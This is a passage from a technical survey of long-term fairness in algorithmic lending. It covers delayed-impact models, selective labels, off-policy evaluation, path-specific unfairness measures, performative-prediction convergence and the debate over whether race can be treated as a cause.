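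When a default cost the bank 4 units, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Profit maximisation and equal opportunity did not lower that average, and their effects on it were similar. When a default cost 10 units, none of the rules lowered it.

The harm from demographic parity depends on the group being small. Under demographic parity, the bank raises the common lending rate until its expected loss on the next borrower in one group cancels its expected profit on the next borrower in the other, weighted by group size. With weights of 0.18 for Black borrowers and 0.82 for white borrowers, the bank can accept a loss on the next Black borrower about 4.6 times as large as its profit on the next white borrower. If the next white borrower repays with probability 0.88, the bank's expected profit is 0.40. It can then accept an expected loss of 1.82 on the next Black borrower,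 who has a 0.44 chance of repaying and whose score falls by 52 points on average. If enough loans are like this one, the score losses outweigh the gains of borrowers who are more likely to repay. White applicants get fewer loans than under profit maximisation, and their average score rises less because the loans they lose would have raised it.

Equal opportunity can also fail to help a disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues proved that it lowers the group's average score under some score distributions, and that under others it gives the group fewer loans than profit maximisation would. They also found that a fairness condition that increases lending to a group is more likely to help if the bank underestimates the group's scores, because the bank would otherwise lend it too little.

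The score distributions and repayment rates came from data, but Liu and colleagues chose the changes of +75 and −150 themselves. The repayment rates also differ slightly from what the model needs, because a person counted as a defaulter after falling at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months, not just a new loan.

### The same model as structural equations

Creager and colleagues rewrote this model as a causal graph with one equation per variable:

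X_1 = f_X(S, U_1)

D_1 = h(S, X_1, V_1)

Y_1 = f_Y(S, X_1, W_1)

X_2 = X_1 + D_1 × (75 Y_1 − 150 (1 − Y_1))

Y_1 records whether the applicant would repay a loan if the bank granted one. Refused applicants also have a value of Y_1, although nobody observes it, and no arrow runs from D_1 to Y_1. The graph includes an arrow from S to Y_1 because the simulations of Liu and colleagues used a separate repayment curve for each group, although most of their theory assumes a common one. Changing the thresholds is a soft intervention that replaces h and leaves the other equations unchanged.

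Creager and colleagues extend the model beyond one step by using the updated score as the input to the next round. Group membership has no direct effect on any score after the first, but it still influences later scores through the bank's thresholds and the repayment curves.

Their general model of sequential decisions, the Fair-MDP, is the loan graph from the background section with extra arrows from S to every decision and every later score. Within one group, the current score contains everything from the past that matters for the future, so the model is a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. When the model covers several groups, the current score no longer contains all of that information, because S persists and people in different groups with equal scores may have different prospects.

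Two groups' average scores can diverge in this model even if S has no effect after the first step. Suppose a bank lends to everyone above a cut-off, each loan raises the borrower's score by 10 points, and each refusal lowers the applicant's by 10. If 70% of one group and 40% of the other start above the cut-off, the first group's average rises by 4 points per step and the second's falls by 2. Nobody crosses the cut-off, so the gap widens by 6 points at every step.

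The drift depends on how much people move across the cut-off. In the earlier example with two score levels, 16% of low scorers rose at each step and 16% of high scorers fell. If two groups followed those probabilities, the gap between them would shrink by about a third per step. Both examples have the same arrows, so the graph alone does not determine whether feedback widens a gap or closes it.

### Outcomes that only borrowers reveal

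Liu and colleagues assumed that the bank knows every equation. A real bank has to estimate the repayment curve from its records, which contain Y_t only for people who got a loan. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels.

Selective labels can prevent the bank's own checks from detecting unfairness. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equality among accepted applicants does not imply equality among all applicants. The extreme case is equal opportunity, which compares groups by the share of people who would repay that received a loan. Among borrowers, that share is 100% in every group, no matter how many good applicants the bank refused.

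Filling the gaps with a model's predictions introduces a different error. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the measured difference between the groups' repayment rates is then off by r_1 e_1 − r_0 e_0, where r is the share of a group that the bank refuses and e is the average prediction error among those it refuses. Suppose the model overestimates repayment by 10 percentage points among refused applicants in both groups, and the bank refuses 30% of group 1 and 60% of group 0. The measured difference is wrong by 3 points, even though the model is equally inaccurate for both groups.

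The gaps can also perpetuate themselves. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) describes a bank that initially overestimates how variable a minority group's risk is. The bank may refuse the group indefinitely and never see the repayments that would correct its estimate, while a subprime lender serves the group at higher interest rates. In that model, a finite subsidy for the bank's early losses is enough to end the trap, because the bank learns the true risk from the loans it makes.

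### Estimating a new rule from the old rule's records

Off-policy evaluation estimates the results of one rule from data collected under another. The simplest method is regression, in which the bank predicts profit from score and group among its past borrowers and applies the prediction to everyone whom the new rule would approve. In the lending graph, score and group are the only common causes of the decision and the repayment, so holding them fixed removes the confounding. But if the bank rarely lent to low scorers under the old rule, it still has few cases from which to predict their repayment.

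Creager and colleagues instead used a doubly robust estimator, which corrects the regression with whatever relevant cases the records do contain. Their formula can be rearranged as an average over all applicants of

m_i + C_i × (u_i − m_i) / p_i

The regression predicts a profit of m_i from applicant i under the new rule, and the recorded profit is u_i. C_i is 1 if the old decision matches the one the new rule would make and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the probability of a match given the applicant's score and group. Each applicant contributes a prediction, and those whose decisions match also contribute the prediction's error, scaled up to represent similar applicants whose decisions do not match.

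Suppose the new rule would lend to people with a score of 560, only a tenth of whom got loans under the old rule. The regression predicts a profit of 0.2 on each, but the true average is a loss of 0.5. Each person who didn't get a loan contributes 0.2, and those who did contribute, on average, 0.2 + (−0.5 − 0.2) / 0.1 = −6.8. The overall average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−6.8) = −0.5, which is correct even though the regression's prediction was wrong.

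The estimator is called doubly robust because only the probabilities p_i or the regression has to be correct, not both. If the probabilities are correct, the correction fixes a bad regression, as in the example. If the regression is correct, its errors average out to zero, so wrong probabilities don't bias the estimate. The correction does add noise, because each low-scoring borrower in the example counts ten times.

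The method still needs overlap, because p_i is zero wherever the old rule never made the new rule's decision. Creager and colleagues generated records under a cut-off of 620 for both groups and created overlap by reversing each decision with probability 0.1. A bank with a strict cut-off would have to make such exceptions deliberately and bear the cost of the extra defaults.

On these simulated records, the doubly robust estimator had a smaller error than plain regression in both groups and across the range of thresholds. The regression did worst at low thresholds, where it had to predict repayment for people who had rarely received loans. Creager and colleagues then used each estimator to choose a pair of thresholds that balanced profit against equal opportunity. The pair chosen with the doubly robust estimator scored better when they tested it on the true equations.

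That experiment covers a single decision. Over several steps, an applicant's record is useful only if every old decision in it matches the new rule. If each match has probability 0.1, three matches in a row have probability 0.001, and each matching applicant must represent a thousand. Researchers therefore tend to use simulations for long-run forecasts.

### A floor under the score, and a wrong repayment curve

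Because all the equations were known, Creager and colleagues could also intervene on parts of the system that the bank does not control. They split the score into two variables, the applicant's underlying creditworthiness and the score that a credit bureau computes from it, and had the bureau raise every score below 600 to 600. This was meant to help the disadvantaged group without using group membership. (The printed equation is min(X, 600), which would cap scores at 600, but the text describes a floor, max(X, 600).)

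The floor raises low credit scores without changing applicants' ability to repay. It makes no difference to a bank with a cut-off above 600. If the cut-off is lower, every applicant passes, including many who are unlikely to repay, and the minority group's average outcome gets worse. Demographic parity was more sensitive to the floor than equal opportunity because it led the bank to make more loans to people with raised scores.

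Creager and colleagues also tested how much a wrong assumption matters after several steps by replacing the two groups' different repayment curves with a single pooled curve. In one version, only the bank used the pooled curve, to set its equal-opportunity thresholds. In the more severe version, the simulated borrowers also repaid according to it. The bank's expected profit hardly changed in either version, but the groups' score changes were more sensitive, especially in the severe one. This is probably because a pooled curve is too optimistic about one group and too pessimistic about the other, so the errors partly cancel in total profit but not in a group's average score change. A bank that validates its model by checking its profit forecasts could therefore miss large errors about what happens to its applicants.

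### A hundred rounds of lending

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes simulations by D'Amour and colleagues at Google that extend the model of Liu and colleagues to 100 steps. People can apply again after repaying or defaulting, and the bank sets its thresholds using the results of its past loans. One version of the bank maximises profit, and the other maximises profit subject to equal opportunity.

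The equal-opportunity bank gave the disadvantaged group many more loans, but the gap in credit scores became wider than under the profit-maximising bank. The equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower threshold for that group, which led to more defaults. Srinivasan notes that whether the group was better off depends on how welfare is measured, since its credit scores were worse but its access to credit was better.

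The simulations also revealed a problem with equal opportunity as a long-run measure. Suppose a bank approves half of the creditworthy applicants in each group in one year and 90% in the next. If group 1 has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, the bank approves 320 of 400, or 80%. If group 2 has 300 and then 100, the bank approves 240 of 400, or 60%. By this measure, the bank treated the groups equally in each year but not over the two years together. Feedback makes this more likely, because past loans change how many people in each group are creditworthy.

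A single run uses one set of assumed numbers. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) varies the assumptions and measures which of them matter. Its lending study covered 768 combinations of the lending rule, the bank's loss from a default, the score changes after repayment and default, and the way scores shift. The study ran each combination repeatedly, for 6,844 runs in total, and then fitted a regression to find what explained the growth in the approval-rate gap.

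The choice of lending rule, either profit maximisation or equal opportunity, explained about 77% of the variation, and the gap grew less under profit maximisation. The bank's loss from a default explained another 9%, and the interaction between that loss and the lending rule also explained 9%. The size of the score drop after a default explained only about 1%. If these results are right, a developer should worry more about the lending rule than about the exact score changes.

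A rule that is very unequal from the beginning can do well on this measure, which is the largest gap during a run minus the gap at the start. The percentages also depend on the ranges that She and colleagues chose. In their model, repayment adds 8 to 20 points and default subtracts 16 to 40, far less than the 75 and 150 in the original model. They call their method a "what-if" analysis and did not check it against real lending, which would require running rules that might harm people. Their conclusion agrees with Liu and colleagues' conclusion, but this is weak support because they took their model of the environment from the same line of work.

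### What follows from an assumed equation

Simulations can refute general claims even when their numbers are invented. Liu and colleagues refuted the claim that demographic parity always benefits a disadvantaged group by supplying a plausible set of equations in which it does not. Predicting a rule's effect on actual borrowers, however, requires a correct transition equation.

A recent simulator shows how much the result can depend on that equation. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models applicants' wealth instead of their scores, and lets groups that the bank often refuses gradually stop applying. When the bank trained under an equal-opportunity condition, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When it trained to reduce the wealth gap, it served nearly everyone, closed the gap and kept two-thirds of the maximum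 profit.

In that simulator, repayment makes a borrower wealthier, while a default leaves wealth unchanged. A loan can therefore never harm the borrower, so generous lending is almost guaranteed to look good. In the model of Liu and colleagues, a default lowers the borrower's credit score by 150 points, so generous lending can do harm. Neither team estimated how a default affects borrowers, but their different assumptions about it explain much of the difference between their conclusions.

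The bank's own interest can also depend on how repayment and default are assumed to change credit scores. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, adapted the score changes of Liu and colleagues and compared lending rules that put more or less weight on fairness, judging each rule on the population it produces. On credit-score data, fairer rules did at least as well on both profit and fairness as rules with a small weight on fairness, and better on one of the two. How much weight this took depended on the assumed effects of repayment and default. They also found that if a bank counts its mistakes and not its profits, its results can improve when applicants become less creditworthy, because fewer of the people it refuses would have repaid.

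Better data than the usual data sets provide could settle some of these disagreements. Palit and colleagues point out that public credit data are snapshots taken under one fixed acceptance rule, with no repeated applications. To estimate how borrowers respond, researchers would need records that follow the same people through several decisions, including some that a strict cut-off would not have made.

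## Repeated bank loans: measuring unfairness several decisions ahead

A bank can apply the same rule to everyone and still refuse one group more often for years, because people in that group start with lower scores and refusals keep their scores low. Hu and Zhang measure this delayed unfairness on a time-lagged causal graph and train a lending model to reduce it. They assume the bank uses the same model at every step, and they define long-term unfairness as an effect of group membership, S, on the decision at a chosen later step, t*.

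The measure combines soft and hard interventions. Deploying the model is a soft intervention on every decision. A hard intervention then changes S from one group to the other, but only along chosen arrows, and S keeps its old value along the rest. The resulting change in the later decision is a path-specific effect.

Choosing the arrows is partly a moral judgement. Hu and Zhang call an attribute "irrelevant" if the bank can justify using it and the bank's decisions do not change it. All other attributes are "relevant". Long-term unfairness is the effect of S that reaches the later decision through relevant attributes and earlier decisions. Short-term unfairness is the effect within a single step, including the direct arrow from S to D_t and any path through an attribute that the bank cannot justify using, such as a postcode that stands in for race. For their calculations, they use the simple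 loan graph, in which every attribute is relevant and the only short-term path is the direct arrow.

### The formula for two decisions

Write s+ for the advantaged group, s− for the protected group, and π(d | x, s) for the probability that the deployed model takes decision d. If t* = 2 and S is s+ along the counted paths, the probability of a loan at the second step is the sum over x_1, d_1 and x_2 of

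P(x_1 | s+) × π(d_1 | x_1, s−) × P(x_2 | x_1, d_1) × π(D_2 = 1 | x_2, s−)

The first factor uses s+, while both decision factors use s−, which blocks the direct arrows from S to the decisions. The transition factor does not involve S because the graph has no arrow from S to X_2. Replacing s+ with s− in the first factor gives the comparison value, and the long-term gap is the difference between the two sums. The gap calculation uses the g-formula twice, with the same decision rule but different starting populations. Each further step adds one transition factor and one decision factor, which also uses s−.

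In the two-score example from the background section, a loan raises anyone's chance of a high score at the next step by 30 percentage points. Suppose that 70% of the advantaged group and 40% of the protected group start with a high score, and that the model lends to 20% of low scorers and 80% of high scorers in the protected group. People who start like the advantaged group then have a 63.6% chance of a high score at step 2, compared with 43.2% for people who start like the protected group. Their chances of a second loan are about 58% and 46%, a long-term gap of 12.2 percentage points.

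That gap is the product of three numbers: the difference in starting scores (0.3), the share of a score difference that remains at the next step (0.68), and the difference in how often the bank lends to high and low scorers (0.6). The bank cannot reduce the second number to zero, because scores persist even without loans. It can eliminate the gap only by lending to high and low scorers equally often, which means ignoring the score.

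Neither measure covers the effect of S on D_2 through the first decision. If the model uses S directly in that decision, S affects D_1, which changes X_2 and, in turn, D_2. Suppose the model lends to 40% of low scorers and 90% of high scorers in the advantaged group. Applying these rates to protected applicants at step 1 alone would raise their approval rate at step 2 from 45.9% to 48.8%. The long-term formula excludes this effect because its first decision factor uses s−, and the short-term measure covers only the effect on D_1. A strict short-term limit at every step keeps the omitted effect small.

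### Turning the limits into a training loss

Ideally, the bank would minimise its prediction errors while keeping the long-term gap and every short-term gap below chosen limits. This is hard to do directly. An approval rate depends on how many people fall on each side of a threshold. A tiny change in the model's weights usually leaves that rate unchanged, which gives the training algorithm no information about how to adjust them. The weights also affect the population at t* through every earlier decision.

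Hu and Zhang deal with the thresholds by replacing counts with smooth penalties. The model computes a number h(x, s) from its weights and approves the loan if the number is at least zero. Instead of counting approvals, the loss uses the logistic function φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). With τ as the limit on the long-term gap, the long-term part of the loss is

½ × [ A + B − 1 − τ ]

where A is the average of φ(−h(x, s−)) over the step-t* attributes of people who start like the advantaged group, and B is the average of φ(h(x, s−)) over those of people who start like the protected group. Minimising this loss lowers the model's output for the first population and raises it for the second. The full loss is a weighted sum of the prediction errors, the long-term part and a similar short-term part.

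This only approximates the original limits. An applicant with h = 3 adds 1 to a count of approvals but 3.05 to the penalty. A weighted sum also lets the model exceed a limit if that reduces errors enough elsewhere. Hu and Zhang acknowledge that the result may be less fair than the user requires.

To deal with the moving population, they retrain repeatedly:

1. Train a first model on the records.
2. Simulate the population up to step t* under the current model, once from each group's starting distribution.
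3. Keep these simulated populations fixed and find the weights that minimise the loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights hardly change.

The procedure retrains the model entirely in simulation until it is stable, so no applicant is exposed to the intermediate models. However, the prediction errors are always calculated from the original records. The model therefore learns to predict outcomes for the population that the old rule produced, even though its own decisions will produce a different population.

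### When retraining converges

The method and its theory come from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies models that change the data on which they are later judged. In one of its examples, a feature X is either +1 or −1, and a model predicts an outcome of 1 with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so the prediction is partly self-fulfilling. Retraining on data produced under θ gives a new slope of 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from zero, repeated retraining gives slopes of 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching the stable model's slope of 0.25. Yet the model with the lowest error on the data it produces has a slope of one third, because stronger predictions make the outcomes easier to predict. A stable model is therefore not always the best one, although Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close when the data respond weakly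 to the model.

Their convergence theorem, Theorem 3.5, uses three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the weights change by one unit.
- The strong convexity γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point.
- The smoothness β is a maximum for how fast the slope of the loss changes when the weights or the data change.

If two models differ by some distance, retraining both reduces or increases that distance by a factor of at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable model if this factor is below 1, or

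ε < γ/β

Hu and Zhang print the ratio upside down, as ε < β/γ, both when they cite the theorem and in their own version of it. Because β is never smaller than γ, this can make the condition too loose. If β = 4 and γ = 1, the correct condition requires a sensitivity below 0.25, but the printed one allows anything below 4. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that retraining can fail to converge when ε is at least γ/β, which a later section illustrates with hospital risk scores. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, also gives the condition as ε < γ/β.

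Hu and Zhang's own contribution is a bound on the sensitivity of the attributes at step t*:

ε ≤ 2mc(t* − 1)

Here m is the largest distance between two attribute values, and c limits how strongly the next attributes respond to a change in the model's weights. At t* = 1 the bound is zero because no decision has yet affected anyone. Each further decision adds the same amount, so the condition 2mc(t* − 1) < γ/β becomes harder to satisfy as the horizon grows. If 2mc = 0.1 and γ/β = 0.25, the theorem guarantees convergence for horizons of up to 3 steps. With the inverted ratio, β/γ = 4, it would seem to guarantee convergence for up to 40 steps.

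Retraining may still converge when the condition fails, since 2mc(t* − 1) is only an upper limit on the sensitivity. In Hu and Zhang's simulations, training converged when the attributes responded weakly enough to the model, though they concede that the theoretical condition may be hard to meet in practice. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one.

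The theorem also assumes that a given model always produces the same data distribution, no matter when the bank deploys it. This holds in Hu and Zhang's procedure because every simulation starts from the same population. A bank that retrained each year on real applicants would start each round with a population already changed by its previous model, so the theorem would not apply.

### Tests on simulated borrowers

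Hu and Zhang tested the method on 5,000 simulated people over 5 steps. They compared it with plain logistic regression and two models trained under the fairness conditions from the previous section, demographic parity and equal opportunity. The figures below are for the first and fifth steps.

| Method | Accuracy | Short-term gap | Long-term gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.912 → 0.917 | 0.152 → 0.174 | 0.058 → 0.340 |
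| Demographic parity | 0.735 → 0.725 | 0.212 → 0.232 | 0.180 → 0.481 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.829 → 0.814 | 0.010 → 0.020 | 0.080 → 0.352 |
| Hu and Zhang | 0.801 → 0.692 | 0.012 → 0.002 | 0.040 → 0.002 |

Their method almost eliminated the long-term gap, but by the fifth step it was wrong about three people in ten, compared with fewer than one in ten for logistic regression. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected because, as the two-score example showed, a model may have to rely less on informative attributes to close the gap.

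A second test started from two payment amounts for each of 3,000 real customers in a Taiwanese credit-card data set and simulated the later steps. Over 4 steps, the long-term gap grew from 0.038 to 0.433 under logistic regression and shrank from 0.064 to 0.003 under Hu and Zhang's method. At the last step, accuracy was 0.816 with logistic regression and 0.687 with Hu and Zhang's method.

Hu and Zhang conclude that ordinary fairness conditions may harm fairness in the long run, but their simulation gives only weak support for this. At every step, it raises the attributes of everyone in one group by 1.0 and everyone in the other by 0.2, whatever the bank decides. This drift alone would make the groups diverge. In the first test, the long-term gap grew by 0.28 under logistic regression, 0.30 under demographic parity and 0.27 under equal opportunity. These similar increases suggest that much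 of the growth came from the drift rather than the choice of fairness condition.

S also affects every later attribute through the drift, but the drawn graph has no arrow for this effect. The graph also lacks an arrow from the model to the attributes. In the simulation, repaying a loan shifts a borrower's attributes by half the model's weights, in the direction that makes approval more likely, and defaulting shifts them by the same amount in the opposite direction. The transition probabilities P(x_2 | x_1, d_1) therefore change whenever the bank changes its model, but the formula treats them as fixed. The bound 2mc(t* − 1) also assumes they are fixed, so it does not strictly apply to Hu and Zhang's simulation.

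These departures did not harm the training because Hu and Zhang gave their method the true update rule. A real bank would have to estimate that rule and, as with the industrial controller, could not learn from a single model's records how attributes respond to other weights. The simulation also draws each decision at random, with a probability that depends on the model's output, so applicants with the same attributes can receive different decisions. A fixed cut-off would remove this overlap.

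### The kite problem

A bank accused of causing a long-term gap might want to know how much of it is due to its own earlier decisions. In the two-score example, the 12.2 points include two routes from the first score to the second loan. One passes through the first decision, and the other exists simply because scores persist:

```
S ---> X_1 ------------> X_2 ---> D_2
          \            /
           ---> D_1 ---
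```

To isolate the route through D_1, the bank must ask what would happen if the first decision were based on the score a person would have had as a member of the advantaged group, while X_2 still depended on the score the same person had as a member of the protected group. This requires two values of X_1 for the same person at once. The records contain only one, and even an experiment that could change S would reveal only one.

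This pattern of paths that split and rejoin is called the "kite". *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) derives the conditions on the graph under which a path-specific effect can be identified. Identification becomes difficult when counted and uncounted paths share the same route from S into a variable and then separate. Counted and uncounted paths can meet at a variable without harm if they continue together, because that variable still needs only one value.

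A change to the example shows what the records leave open. Suppose a loan helps low scorers more than high scorers:

| Present score | Chance of a high score without a loan | With a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| High | 0.8 | 0.9 |

With the same lending rates and starting scores as before, the long-term gap is still 12.2 points. Now consider two assumptions about how protected applicants' first scores would differ if they belonged to the advantaged group:

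- In the first case, 30% would have a high score instead of a low one, and nobody would have a lower score. The route through the first decision then accounts for 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 5.4 points.
- In the second, 60% would have a high score instead of a low one, and 30% would have a low score instead of a high one. The route then accounts for (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1) × 0.6, or 9.7 points.

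Both assumptions imply that 40% of the protected group and 70% of the advantaged group start high, so the records would be identical under either one. Every other possibility gives a value between these two, so the bank could report that its first decision caused between 5.4 and 9.7 of the 12.2 points. More data of the same kind would not narrow the range. In the original example, a loan helped everyone equally, and the answer would have been 3.2 points under either assumption. Researchers can therefore sometimes avoid the problem by making an assumption about the equations that the graph does not supply.

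No kite arises in the simple loan graph, because Hu and Zhang's measure counts every path that starts with the arrow from S to X_1. A kite can appear in more detailed graphs, for example if employment is a relevant attribute that also affects income and the bank decides not to count paths through income. Hu and Zhang propose calculating bounds in such cases but leave this to future work.

*Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026), which deals with medical treatments, states the requirement as "edge consistency", meaning that no intermediate variable may take incompatible values along included and excluded paths. It lists overlap as a separate assumption, so an effect without a kite can still be impossible to estimate from records of decisions made with a strict cut-off.

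### Comparing whole distributions

One way to avoid the kite is to stop separating the paths. Hu, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models*, compare the two groups' entire distributions of attributes at a later step T under the deployed model. This comparison includes every path from S to X_T, so no variable needs two values. They do not discuss the kite. Their stated aim is to reduce group disparities while limiting the direct use of S, partly because the US Supreme Court had recently ruled against race-conscious university admissions.

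Their measure is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the members of one group would have to move to reproduce the distribution of the other. If a low score counts as 0 and a high score as 1, this is the difference between the groups' shares of high scorers. In the original two-score example, with the more generous rule for the advantaged group, 67.5% of that group and 43.2% of the protected group have high scores at step 2, so the distance is 0.243. This distance includes the path from S through the first decision, which both earlier measures omit.

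A small distance between the groups' distributions limits unfairness in later decisions. If a model ignores S and its approval probability changes by at most 2 per unit of distance between applicants, a distance of 0.1 between the distributions guarantees an approval gap of at most 0.2. Hu and colleagues prove this, and a similar result for equal opportunity under further conditions.

A drawback is that the bank can no longer exclude differences it considers justified. It also has to offset effects it did not cause, because some paths from S to X_T bypass its decisions and a new lending model cannot change them. The distance reaches zero only if the effects that pass through decisions cancel those that do not. This may require favouring the disadvantaged group, which conflicts with the limit on using S directly. Hu and colleagues treat the conflict as a trade-off in the training loss and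 accept that there may be no model that closes the gap.

Their method does not require the true update rule. It has three phases:

1. A classifier learns to imitate the decisions in the records.
2. A generative network learns how attributes change after each decision. It produces artificial histories while a second network tries to tell them from real ones.
3. The new lending model replaces the imitation inside this simulator, and training adjusts it by small steps, generating fresh histories each time.

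Hu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated borrowers with six attributes and on 10,000 people based on the Taiwanese data, with ten steps in each case. It matched or beat the 2022 method on both long-term and short-term unfairness, even though they gave the older method the true equations. Models without long-term conditions were more accurate but showed no clear decline in unfairness. The results were similar when they deployed the models from step 10 and followed the population to step 19.

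These tests probably overstate how well the new method works. Hu and colleagues measured fairness on histories from the same generative network used to train the lending model, so any error in how the network models borrowers' responses would affect both training and testing. The network also has to extrapolate wherever the records lack overlap.

### One fixed rule with a fair long run

Both methods use a horizon set in advance and provide little information about what happens after it. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, look for a single fixed rule under which the population settles into a fair state and stays there. They object to updating the rule frequently because the effects of a loan can take years to appear, and because identical applicants would get different decisions before and after each update.

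With a fixed rule and unchanging transition probabilities, each group's scores form a Markov chain. The scores approach the same long-run distribution from any starting point if people can eventually get from any score to any other and do not cycle through the scores with a fixed period. In the original two-score example, if the bank uses the protected group's lending rates for everyone, both groups approach a 50% share of high scorers. The long-term gap of 12.2 points at the second decision shrinks to 3.8 at the fifth and eventually disappears. Two groups settle in different distributions only if the lending rule, repayment or the way scores change differs between them.

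A strict cut-off can break the conditions because, if refused applicants keep their scores, nobody below the cut-off ever moves, and the long-run state depends on where people started. Rateike and colleagues therefore allow only rules that keep every score reachable. Among these rules, they maximise the bank's long-run profit while keeping the long-run gap in equal opportunity to at most 0.01.

Under the same theory, a one-time subsidy that raises a disadvantaged group's scores can speed or slow the approach to the long-run state but does not change that state. Lasting help, through changes to the lending rule, the cost of credit or how people can improve their scores, can change it.

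Rateike and colleagues tested their rule on real credit scores in four categories, using an assumed model of how scores change in which a default leaves the score unchanged. The population reached the same fair state from every starting distribution they tried. Profit was slightly lower than under a model that maximised profit at every step and ignored fairness. A model retrained at each step under a fairness condition reached equal opportunity by lending to everyone. However, the population could pass through unfair states on the way to the fair one. In an earlier version of the paper, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) also tested a rule designed to maximise people's ability to repay. It was fairer than the equal-opportunity rule for about 40 steps and then became highly unfair, so it would have wrongly looked like the fairer rule in a short test.

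The results were worse when Rateike and colleagues had to estimate the transitions from data. They used records on criminal defendants, with simulated changes over time, and decisions made under an older rule. The long-run gap was 0.070, well above both the limit of 0.01 and the 0.009 they achieved with the true transitions. Deploying the resulting rule and updating it with new data for ten steps reduced the gap to 0.010. They attribute the original error to the small amount of historical data. Long-run utility was almost the same in all three cases, so monitoring utility alone would not have revealed the problem.

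For some update rules, no fixed lending rule satisfies the fairness conditions. Rateike and colleagues consider this useful to know, because it means the policymaker has to change the goal or something other than the lending rule.

### Whether race can be a cause

Hu and Zhang's formula begins with the effect of S on a person's first attributes. When S is race, some statisticians deny that this effect has a clear meaning. They follow the dictum "no causation without manipulation", which Paul Holland popularized in 1986. On this view, a causal effect compares the results of two actions that someone could take. Nobody can assign a person a different race, and it is unclear whether the person's parents, birthplace and neighbourhood would have to change too, so do(S = s+) does not describe a definite experiment.

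One reply, which James Greiner and Donald Rubin developed in 2011, is to study perceived race instead. For example, an experimenter can send employers identical applications under different names. This approach works even better for software, since a bank can change the value of S in a file and run the model again. But the approach only gives meaning to the direct arrow from S to D_t. Changing that value does not change the applicant's financial history, so the reply explains short-term unfairness but not the long-term measure.

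Another reply is to consider changing people's attributes, such as income, instead of their race. Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed in 2014 that some estimates of racial effects describe how much of a disparity would remain if two groups had the same distribution of an attribute such as childhood income. The long-term formula allows a similar reading, because s+ appears only in P(x_1 | s+). The long-term gap is then the amount by which the protected group's later approval rate would rise if its members started with the advantaged group's distribution of attributes. That change is a soft intervention on X_1, which a government could at least approximate with grants or debt relief. The gap has the same value under this reading, but interpreting it no longer requires any claim about changing a person's race.

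A third option is to divide the cause into parts that someone could change separately. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops this approach for treatments in general. Its theory is consistent with the dictum, and future experiments could test its claims about separate paths. For race, the parts might include a name, a neighbourhood or a school. Dividing the cause doesn't remove the kite, because both routes in the example pass through the same first score.

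Judea Pearl rejects the dictum, holding that a model's equations define an effect whether or not anyone could carry out the intervention. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection in 2020, using sex as their main example. They argue that such a category partly consists of the social facts drawn as its effects. If living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what it means to belong to a racial group, an arrow from race to neighbourhood misdescribes the relation, and no set of equations can correct the error.

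The interpretation based on starting attributes is the safest for a bank, because neither objection applies to it and it requires no new calculation. However, it supports a weaker conclusion, since it shows only how far unequal starting points would affect later loans under a given model, not why the groups started unequal or who is responsible.

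## Risk predictions in lending and schools: separating a prediction's effect from the facts behind it

Some lenders charge a higher interest rate to people with a high predicted risk of default. The higher rate means larger payments, which make default more likely, so the prediction helps cause defaults. The lender's records will show many defaults among these borrowers, some caused by the facts behind the prediction, such as heavy debts, and others by the prediction itself.

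With D_t as the predicted risk and Y_t as default, one slice of the time-lagged graph looks like this:

```
X_t ------------> Y_t
   \            /
    ---> D_t ---
```

The interest rate is not drawn, so the arrow from D_t to Y_t represents the path through it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when a lender can separate the two paths into Y_t using its records. They want to find

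M(x, d) = E[Y_t | X_t = x, do(D_t = d)]

which is the expected outcome for someone with attributes x if the prediction were set to d. A lender that knew M could forecast defaults under a new model before deploying it, by inserting the new model's prediction for each applicant.

The graph assumes that no hidden factor influences both the prediction and the outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that predictions do not change the attributes, that a model affects people only through its predictions, and that nobody's outcome depends on a prediction about someone else.

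### Why an exact predictor hides its own effect

Let x measure an applicant's debts on a scale from 0 to 1, and let d be the chance of default that the lender's model predicts. The lender uses d to set the interest rate, which also affects default, so suppose that the actual chance of default is 0.1x + 0.5d. If the model predicts d = 0.2x, the actual chance is 0.1x + 0.1x = 0.2x, so the predictions are correct. An applicant with x = 0.5 has a 10% risk, half of it due to debts and half to the interest rate that the prediction led to.

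The records would look the same if predictions had no effect and the chance of default were 0.2x. But halving every prediction would lower the risk of the applicant with x = 0.5 to 7.5% if predictions affect default, and leave it at 10% if they don't.

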